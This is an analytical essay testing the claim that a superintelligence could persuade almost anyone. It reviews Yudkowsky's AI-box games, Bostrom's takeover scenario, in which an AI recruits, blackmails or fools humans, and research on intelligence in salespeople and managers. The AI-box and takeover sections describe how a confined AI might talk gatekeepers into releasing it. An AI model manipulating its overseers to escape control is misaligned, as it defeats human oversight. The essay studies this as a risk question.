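# Does intelligence confer unlimited persuasive power? Evidence from human persuaders, prison escapes and social engineering

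## The claim and how to test it

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. People who worry about building one often argue that it would not need weapons or a body to be dangerous, because it could talk humans into acting for it. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, without force or payment. Some human persuaders have left records good enough to study, including salespeople, orators, telephone fraudsters and prisoners who tricked their way past a guard. We can use these records to check how much persuasion depends on the persuader's intelligence and how much it depends on the person being persuaded and the rules that person must follow.

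The strong form of the claim is that a superintelligence could get nearly any person to do nearly anything through words. In one weaker form, it would only be more persuasive than the best human. In another, it would be just slightly more persuasive but could talk to a large part of humanity at once. Writers use "superpersuasion" for all of these. The word means persuasion clearly beyond what the most persuasive humans achieve, which is very vague unless the writer specifies how far beyond.

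### Proponents and sceptics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, stated the strong form of the claim on a web page in 2002. Some people had proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that the people reading the screen were the weak point, however well the hardware was sealed, because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He then tried to demonstrate this in role-played games against volunteers, winning some and losing others.

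The usual answer to Yudkowsky is that no words could move a person who had firmly resolved not to be moved. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) replies that searching one's mind for such words and finding none does not prove that none exist. That seems right, but it leaves open whether such words do exist, and introspection will not settle the question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a wider theory. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and social manipulation. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and arguing well. An AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, persuade gatekeepers to release it, and persuade states and organisations to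 adopt some course of action. Bostrom also warned against picturing a superintelligence as a clever but awkward nerd, since a system good enough at improving itself could develop whatever social skills it lacked.

Bostrom uses "superpower" to mean an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), notes for a reading group on his book. Taken literally, an AI with a persuasion superpower would be more persuasive than all the world's advertisers, diplomats, preachers and swindlers put together.

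Yet a takeover scenario in the same chapter of Bostrom's book, borrowed from Yudkowsky, requires far less persuasive power. An AI designs molecules, orders them by email from commercial laboratories, and then needs one person to mix the vials. Anybody with an internet connection will do, and the AI may pay, blackmail or fool them. Bostrom remarked that this step takes no more than human intelligence. So an AI could be dangerous without being able to persuade any particular person. Finding one pliable stranger among billions is much easier than persuading a particular guard who has decided to refuse. People arguing about superintelligence often switch between these two tasks.

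*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops the version that relies on scale. An AI could back many ambitious humans, give more help to those who make progress, and wait for a crisis. The post argues that since human dictators have taken over countries with human powers of persuasion, the AI would need only a small edge and patience. Suppose an ordinary message wins over 2 listeners in 100 and an AI's message wins over 3. Nobody would notice the difference in a single conversation, but over 100 million conversations it comes to a million extra people. The AI's advantage then depends on its throughput, meaning how much text it can produce in a given time, and on its access to an audience.

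The post also reports a friend's objection that societies notice new tricks and push back, whereas software can be fine one minute and hacked the next. A commenter raised a different doubt, that evolution may already have pushed human persuasion fairly close to whatever limit it has, because persuading others has long helped humans reproduce, while mathematics mostly has not. The commenter was unsure, given how well language models already argue.

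Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed in 2023 as a sceptic about AI risk, flatly denies the strong form of the claim. He is confident that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", because "Words don't work that way." Caplan (2017) also called Yudkowsky's fears of AI catastrophe "fanciful" and paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, in return for an inflation-adjusted $200 if hostile AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

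Caplan's example is about as hard as persuasion can get, because the persuader has only ten words and the listener would lose everything by complying. If Caplan is right, "nearly anything" has at least one large exception. But his example doesn't test an AI that talks to someone every day for a year and asks for modest favours. Yudkowsky's games lasted at least two hours, and the gatekeeper had only to agree, in play, to open a box. It is quite possible that Caplan and Yudkowsky are both right about their own cases.

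### Five levels

The disputants have very different feats in mind, so a scale is useful. An anonymous forum post on the levels of superpersuasion offers one with five steps, the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the persuader can do | The author's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | None: the author thinks AI is already there |
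| 2. Ordinary human | Match an acquaintance who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealer | People often persuade by giving something back, and a program has no money, company or status to give |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and win someone over to a cause they would never have chosen | Such leaders owed a lot to their circumstances and to their means of reaching crowds |
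| 4a. Charismatic leader, multiplied | Do the same with a great many people at once, choosing the appeal that suits each | Sorting people into about a hundred types may work nearly as well as tailoring to individuals |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they never normally would, by means that look incomprehensible | Human hypnosis seems to need a suggestible subject, and cannot make people do just anything |
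| 5. Arbitrary control | Produce any action the body can perform, for instance by playing a noise that makes an arm move one inch | A brain may be too chaotic to predict, and conversation too narrow a channel to steer it |

The author guesses that level 4a is possible and says it could be quite scary, but would be surprised if anything above it were possible, and very surprised by level 5. The author also mentions that prisoners generally fail to talk their way out of prison, as a reason to think that people can contain a human-level mind.

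Only levels 4a and up count as superpersuasion. A persuader at level 4a reaches more people than any human has, but sways each listener about as strongly as history's best persuaders did. The strong form of the claim requires at least level 4b and, taken literally, something close to level 5.

An argument for Level 5 comes from artificial neural networks. Researchers who know a network's internal numbers can construct innocent-looking inputs that force a chosen output. If brains are similar, some sequence of words or sounds might do the same to a person. But an AI would have trouble getting the equivalent numbers for a brain, because in conversation it sees only what a person types or says, which reveals little about the brain's state. Small unmeasured differences can also grow until a forecast is worthless, as they do with the weather.

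Philosophers have long imagined the effect at the top of this scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes the ordinary manipulation of daily life from "global" manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's beliefs and desires. In thought experiments, global manipulation is typically achieved through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or a radical programme of indoctrination. The strong form of the persuasion claim is that talk can have comparable power.

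One weakness of the five levels is that they combine several quantities, such as how many people are persuaded and how serious the act is. A persuader might move one person in a thousand to do something terrible, or nine in ten to do something trivial, and it isn't obvious which ranks higher. The cases are easier to compare if each quantity is considered separately.

### One door, five requests

Some people who discuss superpersuasion include bribery, blackmail and lies as well as ordinary conversation. A reader who thinks only of conversation will find the claim much stranger than its proponents intend. Suppose a night guard sits by the locked door of an archive and a stranger wants it open.

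The stranger might say that water is coming through the archive ceiling, which is true, and invite the guard to listen at the door. The guard hears dripping, thinks about the damage and opens up. This is the clearest case of persuasion, because the guard acts on a reason and can check it. If there is no leak and the stranger poses as a plumber sent by the landlord, the method is deception. Security specialists use the term social engineering for getting people to give access, money or information by deceiving them about who is asking or why. The false identity or account, here the plumber story, is called the pretext. The stranger could also offer the guard £500, which is payment, or threaten to have the guard beaten up on the way home. Finally, the stranger might really be the guard's head of security and use that authority to order the door open, without giving a reason or being expected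 to give one.

The door opens in all five cases, but intelligence contributes a different amount to each. A clever stranger may be better at finding a reason that moves this guard, or at posing as a plumber well enough to get through a few questions. The £500 works about as well whether a dull or a brilliant person offers it, and the order works because of the job title. Counting all five successes as "persuasion" would attribute the effects of money and rank to intelligence. A superintelligence might acquire money or rank of its own, but its ability to do so is separate from its power over a listener.

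Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) uses a common three-way division into persuasion, coercion and manipulation. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* summarises the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who counts authority among seven principles of influence, along with others such as scarcity and conformity. On the broad definition, a successful lie is also persuasion, since it changes what people do by communicating with them. Keeping deception separate is still useful in practice, because a phone call to the landlord exposes a false plumber but does not undermine a true report of a leak.

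Real cases mix the methods. For example, a forged order from the head of security combines deception with authority. Yudkowsky's games are unusual in how much they exclude. The person playing the AI may lie within the game but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count as a win.

### What to ask of each case

The same few questions apply to a car salesman, an escaped prisoner and a chatbot. One is who asked whom for what. A fraudster may be able to try any of ten thousand employees, while a prisoner must persuade the officer on duty. Another is what the target would lose by complying. Holding a door takes a second, but helping someone escape can end a career and lead to prison. People agree to small requests all the time, so even many successes with them are weak evidence that someone could persuade a target to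 make a large sacrifice.

What checks stood in the way? Many organisations have institutional resistance, meaning rules, checks and training that make persuading one person insufficient to get a request granted. The archive might require two keys, or the guard might have to make a call-back check, confirming the request with the supposed requester through a channel already known to be genuine. Yudkowsky's rules let one gatekeeper decide alone, so his games could not test institutional resistance.

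Intelligence tests are better evidence of a persuader's intelligence than the persuader's success, although storytellers tend to assume that a con artist who got in must have been brilliant. The tests measure general mental ability, the shared factor behind performance on many different mental tasks, and some studies compare test scores with results at work. No score exists for most famous persuaders, and even a score would need interpreting. Bostrom pointed out that if an imaginary AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know from that number what it could do.

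The remaining question is how many attempts failed, and here the record is usually at its worst.

### Failures that nobody writes down

If 1,000 people each telephone a different office, pretending to be a technician who needs a password, and 20 of them get one, the base rate of success is 2%. The base rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. But newspapers report the 20 break-ins and not the 980 failed calls, so someone who knows the subject from newspapers has read only about attempts that succeeded.

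That reader could also be misled about why the callers succeeded. If 18 of the 20 successful callers were smooth, confident talkers, the reader might conclude that confidence helps people get passwords. But if 882 of the 980 callers who failed were equally smooth, then 90 per cent of both groups were confident, and confidence made no difference. The reader couldn't learn this from the successes alone. Anyone who studies persuasion through its legends risks making the same mistake about high intelligence.

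Yudkowsky's games are a small real example. The public web page listed two of them, and *Shut up and do the impossible!* later disclosed three more that Yudkowsky had never got around to adding. He lost two of those three.

Researchers who have counted properly report their results in a few standard terms. A correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values spread around their average. On IQ tests one SD is 15 points, so a score of 130 is two SDs above the average of 100. A percentage point (pp) is the unit for differences between percentages, or between positions on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. A rise from 2% to 3% is therefore one point, even though the number of people grows by half.

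A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The interval is roughly 1.3% to 3.1% for the 20 passwords in 1,000 calls, and about 16% to 100% for a persuader who succeeded in both of two attempts.

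## The AI-box games

In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI locked inside a computer, and both times he talked a volunteer into letting him out. Other people have copied the game ever since.

In an AI-box game, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays an AI whose makers have cut it off from the world, and the other plays a gatekeeper with the power to release it. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to the release before time is up; otherwise the gatekeeper wins. The AI player seems to have little chance, because the gatekeeper knows beforehand exactly what the AI player wants. Under Yudkowsky's published protocol, the gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or a flat refusal, and may even drop out of character, but may not stop talking.

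### Rules that affect the evidence

The bans on real bribes, real threats and trick releases make a win harder to explain away. Under Yudkowsky's even stricter protocol, the AI player doesn't win by persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a molecular factory or grant limited internet access, though a real AI could probably use either to escape. In one later game, the AI player lost despite obtaining hospital databases, live video from people's phones and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere.

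Other rules help the AI player, who decides how the imaginary world behaves. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients. The gatekeeper also has full authority to release the AI and isn't allowed to consult friends or a committee. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but said he was not testing that.

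Both players must keep the conversation secret unless both agree to publish it. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a winning conversation would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and learn nothing, since the AI player would have used a different approach on them. That is a fair point, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI. For example, a gatekeeper who worries about AI might release the player because a reported win would make the public worry too. A reader of a later game suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few narrow questions, such as whether the gatekeeper had given in for this reason.

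Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after his first two wins. For those games, he and his opponents had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he kept to the AI player's restrictions anyway. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", a caveat many people leave out when they retell the story.

### The record

Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, would have received $10 for holding out, and his second, David McFadzean, $20. Yudkowsky's policy at the time was to play only against people who proposed boxing as a safety measure and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them.

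The next three games came about because strangers had begun offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could get out. He thought they were mostly curious, and not sincerely convinced that a superhuman AI would fail against them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then won the first game and lost the other two. He stopped after that because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

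The most active player after him was Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage claimed two victories, but only one was as the AI. In the other, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper, and the AI player conceded after 80 minutes. The win as the AI came against SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as gatekeeper and who paid $20 to play and another $40 after losing. A third player, who had beaten Tuxedage in a six-hour game earlier that year, read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had kept to the rules.

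Tuxedage received many challenges and accepted the two highest bidders, who each paid $300 to play and owed $750 more if they released the AI. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013), Tuxedage reported losing both games. The first gatekeeper, Alexei, had negotiated a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide what was true in the imaginary world. The second, an anonymous player, held out for five hours under the usual rules. Tuxedage had prepared harder for Alexei than for any earlier opponent, and thought the play had been better than in the previous two games.

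Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses, but that total combines games played as the AI and as the gatekeeper. As the AI, Tuxedage won one game in four.

Later reports come from people who played once or twice. In 2015 an AI player won and, with the gatekeeper's consent, published the conversation. One reader promptly replied that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, a reaction Yudkowsky had predicted. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch described giving in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. The two typed to each other from separate rooms and didn't bet money, since $20 means little to a well-paid software engineer.

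| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Cost to the gatekeeper of agreeing | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | First paying challenger | Large; offers ran to $5,000 | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Second paying challenger | Large | No |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Third paying challenger | Large | No |
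| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | — | No |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | — | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Yes |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | No |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Nothing | Yes |

Language models have added little evidence so far. In October 2025 someone asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to play a safety researcher talking to a confined AI. In its written reasoning, Claude identified the set-up as an attempt to make it act out being manipulated, and objected. Even a completed game of this kind would test whether a model gives in, not whether a person does.

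### How often does the AI player win?

Yudkowsky won three of his five games, or 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 15% to 95%. A player who normally wins one game in six could just about have produced that record by chance, and so could a player who almost never loses. Tuxedage won one game in four, which is compatible with a win rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Pooling the two players gives four wins in nine games and an interval of roughly 14% to 79%, but pooling is generous because it treats two different people as one persuader.

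These intervals also assume that the recorded games are a fair sample of all games, which they almost certainly are not. A gatekeeper who wins has nothing surprising to report, so many of these wins probably go unrecorded. Two readers mentioned unreported wins as gatekeeper in the comments on Datawitch's post. One wondered how many others had won without writing it up, and the other described an easy win in about 2015. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that AI wins were "definitely the exception", out of "many many" games played.

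Nobody knows how many games went unreported, but even a modest number of missing gatekeeper wins would substantially lower the AI player's success rate. The reports above contain six wins for the AI player. If gatekeepers won another 50 games that nobody reported, the success rate is about one in ten. Faulty memory can also add games that never took place. A reader of Tuxedage recalled an old series in which every gatekeeper but one let the AI out, but admitted to an "extremely fallible memory" and could not find the source.

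The players also selected themselves. Hardly anyone volunteers to play the AI without expecting to be good at it, so a typical person would presumably do worse in that role. The gatekeepers were mostly people who regularly discussed superintelligence online. They may have been unusually willing to accept the conclusion of a strange argument, and a prison officer or a bank clerk might have been much harder to persuade.

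### Did money make gatekeepers harder to persuade?

Yudkowsky won both of his games for $10 or $20 but only one of the three for large sums. Gatekeepers may become much harder to persuade once they have something to lose. The gatekeeper who lost for a large sum fits this explanation, because he had intended to be indifferent to the money and curious about the methods. He later said he would bet against Yudkowsky in any game where the gatekeeper had a real outside motive to win.

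But the numbers alone are weak evidence that the stakes mattered. If stakes made no difference and Yudkowsky was bound to lose two of his five games, the chance that both losses would fall among the three high-stakes games would be 3 in 10.

Tuxedage's three games with known stakes strengthen the pattern. With them included, the two players won all three games in which agreeing would have cost the gatekeeper $40 or less, and one of the five in which it would have cost far more. If stakes made no difference, the four wins would include all three low-stakes games only 1 time in 14. This suggests that stakes matter, but if they were also low in the game Tuxedage lost in January 2013, including that game raises the chance of a pattern at least this strong to 1 in 6.

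Other things changed along with the money. Yudkowsky's later opponents were no longer the people who had publicly defended boxing. Tuxedage chose gatekeepers by auction, and someone who bids hundreds of dollars to play is probably more determined than average. Alexei had his rule change. The anonymous gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier reports closely and believed he might well have lost without them. I still suspect that money matters, since people generally resist harder when giving in costs them more, but these games can't show how much.

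It is also unclear whether playing for money makes the game more realistic. A gatekeeper with no money at stake can release the AI if that seems best for the imaginary world, but one who stands to lose $750 has a reason to refuse anyway. Real gatekeepers would have far more to fear than losing $750, but they might also have far more to gain if the AI really could cure their diseases, and a cash stake represents only the possible loss.

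Two readers of Datawitch have offered larger stakes. One proposed to play gatekeeper at odds of 10 to 1, risking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. The other offered similar terms. At those odds, the AI player would profit on average by winning more than one game in eleven, and a player with a true win rate of 60% could expect to make $5,600 per game. A few dozen such games, announced in advance, would be much better evidence than everything in the table. But Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both found the game miserable to play, so if they declined, it would not prove that they expected to lose.

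### What a win is evidence of

The games do refute the claim Yudkowsky designed them to test, that no words could move someone who had resolved to refuse. SoundLogic put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, then at 10% after hearing about earlier games, and lost. Datawitch at first saw no point in playing, believing it was impossible to lose. We hear about such people mainly when they turn out to be wrong, but if the AI player wins even one game in ten, a gatekeeper who puts the chance at 1% underestimates it tenfold.

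The AI players were no better at forecasting. Before the two expensive games, Tuxedage gave a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, but lost both. If both estimates had been right and the games independent, the chance of losing both would have been 1.5%. Tuxedage gave the 90% estimate before the rule change, which explains some of the error. Skill at persuasion apparently did not make Tuxedage good at judging whom it would work on.

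Datawitch also concludes that if a person can win under such handicaps, a superintelligence would do much better. Ra had only a few hours, could get out only if Datawitch said so, and was by Datawitch's account smart and charismatic but not excessively so. A real AI could have years, and might know far more about its gatekeeper. This is a reasonable argument that human players haven't reached the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't show where that limit is, or that a superintelligence would win against nearly everyone.

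The main objection is that every gatekeeper knew it was a game. As one reader told Datawitch, letting Ra out did not release a dangerous superintelligence, so it is little evidence of what Datawitch would do if it could. Datawitch replied that the AI player also has handicaps, and that these needn't exactly offset the lower stakes for a win to count as weak evidence. I think "weak evidence" is about right. The request looks enormous within the game, but in reality the gatekeeper types a short phrase, loses a few dollars at most in the typical win, and has an interesting story to tell afterwards. Most of the AI's wins therefore belong with the small favours in terms of what the target stood to lose.

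The persuasion may not last, either. When a reader asked SoundLogic whether he still endorsed his decision to release the AI, he wanted a week to think, and later answered that he did not. He said the game had put him into something like a "let the AI out of the box phase", which had lasted quite a while. With a real AI, one wrong decision may be enough, even if the person later regrets it. But his answer suggests that Tuxedage changed his state of mind temporarily rather than his settled beliefs, and a plan that depends on someone's cooperation for months would need a more lasting change.

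The games provide almost no direct evidence about the persuader's intelligence, because nobody measured it. The nearest thing to evidence is one person's impression, that of the anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage after five tiring hours. This gatekeeper thought that the skills needed to hold out had little to do with most forms of intelligence, and that people who play to prove they can't be outsmarted have misunderstood the challenge. If that impression is right, cleverness doesn't make gatekeepers much harder to persuade, and the same may be true of the people who decide whether an AI system is ready for release.

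### More than one gatekeeper

Yudkowsky's rules set a single gatekeeper with full authority to release the AI, and organisations can change both conditions. In 2002 he suggested variants that do so. In one, the AI player must persuade a whole committee or a majority of it. In another, the gatekeeper can physically release the AI but is not authorised to. He said he had no time to run these and left them to others.

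One game came close by accident. The AI player who obtained the hospital databases had met a gatekeeper who behaved like a government office, replying that the law forbade some test or that a colleague would have to check first. Each proposal took about three times as long as it should have, and the player ran out of time after 2 hours and 20 minutes. The colleagues were imaginary and the gatekeeper could have said yes at any moment, but the delays used up the time the player needed for persuasion.

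The original picture of a sealed computer with one guard is now partly out of date. Datawitch pointed out that OpenAI and Google gave their AI systems internet access within months of launching them, and the AI didn't have to persuade anyone to do it. Another reader answered that people at these companies still read a model's output and decide whether to approve it for release, and that they are probably too sure of their own judgement. Those people resemble gatekeepers, except that they have colleagues, a test procedure and more than two hours.

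## Intelligence and success among salespeople and managers

Unlike the AI-box players, many salespeople and managers have taken intelligence tests, and psychologists have compared their scores with their job performance. Both jobs largely involve getting other people to do things. Selling is closer to persuasion, because a customer can refuse, while a manager can use authority as well as argument.

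### Customers and supervisors

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies of what predicts success in selling. General mental ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople, but only 0.04 with actual sales. Squaring these correlations shows that mental ability accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings and less than 0.2% of the variation in sales.

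Intelligence hardly predicted actual sales, but Vinchur and colleagues found that some other traits did. Sales correlated 0.41 with striving for achievement and 0.26 with potency, an aspect of extraversion. Sales figures were therefore not too noisy to predict, even though a mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better one with a poor territory.

Older salespeople, like bright ones, have good ratings but unremarkable sales. Business Psychology's *Latest Findings* suggests that both groups may spend time mentoring colleagues, which raises the colleagues' sales but lowers the mentors' own. Another possibility is that intelligence helps bright salespeople impress their supervisors but not persuade customers.

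Hiring also affects these numbers. If firms turn away applicants who can't understand the product, salespeople differ less in intelligence than the public does, and a narrower range of scores usually produces a smaller correlation. This effect, called range restriction, probably makes 0.04 an underestimate for people in general. But it should shrink the correlation with ratings too, so it doesn't easily explain why that correlation is ten times as large.

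### Bright salespeople with and without social skill

In *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008) proposed that mental ability helps salespeople only if they are also good with people. They first studied all 171 salespeople at a Dutch company that sold print advertising. Each salesperson had 20 minutes to solve 40 puzzles made of abstract figures. The salespeople also rated themselves on ten statements about social competence, such as "I deal effectively with people". The company supplied each person's sales for the previous year, and the researchers subtracted their sales target to allow for differences between regions.

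Mental ability alone correlated −0.16 with sales, so the brighter salespeople sold slightly less. Social competence alone made no difference. But sales rose with mental ability among salespeople with high social competence and fell with it among those with low social competence. Verbeke and colleagues suspect that a bright salesperson who can't read people explains things in ways customers can't follow or makes them feel stupid, so that customers stop saying what they need. They borrow the label "competent jerks" for such salespeople.

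The second sample was 107 salespeople who sold more complicated products for 31 Dutch firms, in fields such as banking, consultancy and IT. Some firms would not release sales figures, so sales managers rated each person against the company's average and were told to base the ratings on sales data. Mental ability correlated 0.01 with these ratings, and again it helped only people with high social competence.

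The combined effect of mental ability and social competence was modest, explaining an extra 2% of the variation in performance in the first sample and 7% in the second. In the second sample, the published coefficients imply that a salesperson one SD above average on both traits would perform about 0.4 SD above average, while one with high mental ability but low social competence would perform about 0.4 SD below average.

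The pattern is less clear in the first sample. Bright salespeople with low social competence still come last, at about 0.3 SD below average. Verbeke and colleagues rank those high on both traits first, but according to the coefficients, people low on both did slightly better. The difference is too small to mean much, though it weakens the claim that the best sellers are both clever and socially skilled. The researchers noticed that people low on both had done relatively well, and guessed that customers found them unthreatening.

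The advertising company also had sales scripts, and salespeople who liked following set procedures sold more, while bright salespeople who liked inventing their own solutions sold less. This suggests that intelligence does little to help sell a simple product, since someone else has already worked out what to say.

Social competence is the weakest measurement here, because the salespeople rated themselves and may not have known how customers saw them. Their self-ratings were almost unrelated to mental ability, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.04.

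### Why a leader could be too clever

In 1985, Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, published a mathematical theory of why intelligence might reduce influence. His summary in *Abstracts 1-199* describes four models, each adding an assumption to the one before.

In the first, people accept influence from anyone more intelligent than they are, so a leader's influence depends on what share of the group the leader outscores. On the IQ scale Simonton used, which has an SD of 16, someone with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of people, someone with 116 outscores 84%, and someone with 132 outscores 98%. The first 16 points above 100 add 34 percentage points, and the next 16 add only 14. Above about 120, extra intelligence adds little influence but never reduces it.

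The second model adds that followers must understand the leader. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to one SD (16 IQ points) more intelligent than themselves. A leader's potential followers therefore range from the leader's own level down to 16 points below it. This range contains the most people when it is centered on the average IQ of 100, so the ideal leader has an IQ of 108 and followers between 92 and 108.

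But a leader with an IQ of 108 has many cleverer rivals, who can find fault with the leader's proposals. The third model therefore takes the share of people who can understand the leader and subtracts the share who are cleverer.

| Leader's IQ | Share who can follow the leader | Share cleverer than the leader | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 116 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
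| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

As a leader's IQ rises from 108 to 119, the number of followers falls, but the number of critics falls faster. Above 119, few critics remain, while the number of followers keeps falling.

A leader has the most influence at about 1.2 SDs above the group's mean. If Φ(z) is the share of the group that scores below a leader who is z SDs above the mean, followers make up Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) of the group and critics make up 1 − Φ(z). The difference is 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1, which is largest where the bell curve is half as high at z as at z − 1. This happens at z = ½ + ln 2.

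The fourth model applies this to groups that differ in average intelligence. If a group's mean IQ is 110, its ideal leader's is about 129. The ideal gap between leader and group ranges from 8 to 20 points, and it is larger where the group cares more about getting a task done than about its members' feelings.

All the models that predict a decline assume that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. A leader who did might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If simplifying worked on everyone, everyone would understand, and the first model, in which intelligence never hurts, would apply. The assumption is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI. A manager addressing a mixed group has to choose one level of difficulty, but a chatbot that talks to each person privately can choose a level for each, so the cleverer listeners never hear the simple version.

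### The test on middle managers

More than thirty years later, Simonton and two colleagues tested the theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017). They studied 379 mid-level managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight colleagues, mostly subordinates but also peers and the manager's own boss, rated each manager on leadership behaviour such as inspiring people, setting strategy and helping subordinates reach their goals. The companies' personnel departments supplied the raters' names so that managers could not pick their friends.

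For practical reasons, only 171 of the managers had intelligence scores, which came from a supervised 12-minute test. Their average IQ was about 111. The researchers assumed that the managers' subordinates averaged about 106, and predicted that ratings would peak for managers 1.2 standard deviations (18 points) above that, at an IQ of about 124.

The ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, which is within sampling error of the prediction. At an IQ of 106, ratings rose at a rate of about 0.55 SD per SD of intelligence. At 128, they fell at a rate of 0.61 SD per SD. Eight of the ten styles that people associate with good leadership showed this rise and fall, one of them only by a lenient statistical standard. Fitting a straight line would have hidden nearly all of this pattern, because the rise and fall largely cancel out.

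The evidence for a decline comes from few people. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 40 of the 171 managers were above the peak, and about ten had an IQ of 128 or more. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, so ratings that rose and then levelled off could have produced much the same curve. There is therefore decent evidence that extra intelligence stops improving managers' ratings at an IQ somewhere around 120, and weaker evidence that it starts to lower them.

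Promotion might also create a false decline. Suppose a firm scores its staff from 1 to 9 on cleverness and from 1 to 9 on charm, and the two are unrelated. It promotes anyone whose total is at least 10. Someone with 9 for cleverness gets promoted whatever their charm, so the cleverest managers average 5 for charm. Someone with 5 for cleverness needs at least 5 for charm, so these managers average 7. The cleverest managers therefore seem to lack charm, although cleverness did not reduce it. None of the companies reported selecting people by intelligence test, but they may still have promoted people who seemed clever. Such selection could explain part of the fall above 120, but not the rise below it.

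Antonakis and colleagues also stress that they measured how others perceived managers, not what the managers achieved. They cite Simonton's earlier data on 41 US presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, but the brightest presidents tended to win elections by the narrowest margins. They also cite research showing that people in the top 1% of intelligence are over-represented among the heads of Fortune 500 companies. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* also reports that groups with smarter leaders do better by objective measures.

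Using ratings in place of results is usually a weakness in a study, and it is one here if the question is who would run a company well. But ratings are useful for studying whether clever people are more persuasive, because they reflect how people come across. For the same reason, a president's margin of victory may be better evidence of persuasion than historians' opinion of the presidency. A superintelligence could be an excellent strategist and still have trouble winning people over.

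### Evidence on the other side

Middle managers are a narrow group. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Unlike in the sales studies, the correlation did not depend on whether the original researchers measured leadership by people's perceptions or by objective results. Brighter people therefore do somewhat better as leaders on average, which is compatible with a peak near an IQ of 120 because most people score below that.

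Judge and colleagues also found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed than to their test scores. This could be partly because people assume that someone in charge is clever. But seeming clever may also be an advantage in itself, and Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, found that one way to seem clever is to be good at inventing satisfying, accurate-sounding nonsense. In two studies with 1,017 participants in total, observers judged people who were better at this to be more intelligent, and those people did tend to be more intelligent.

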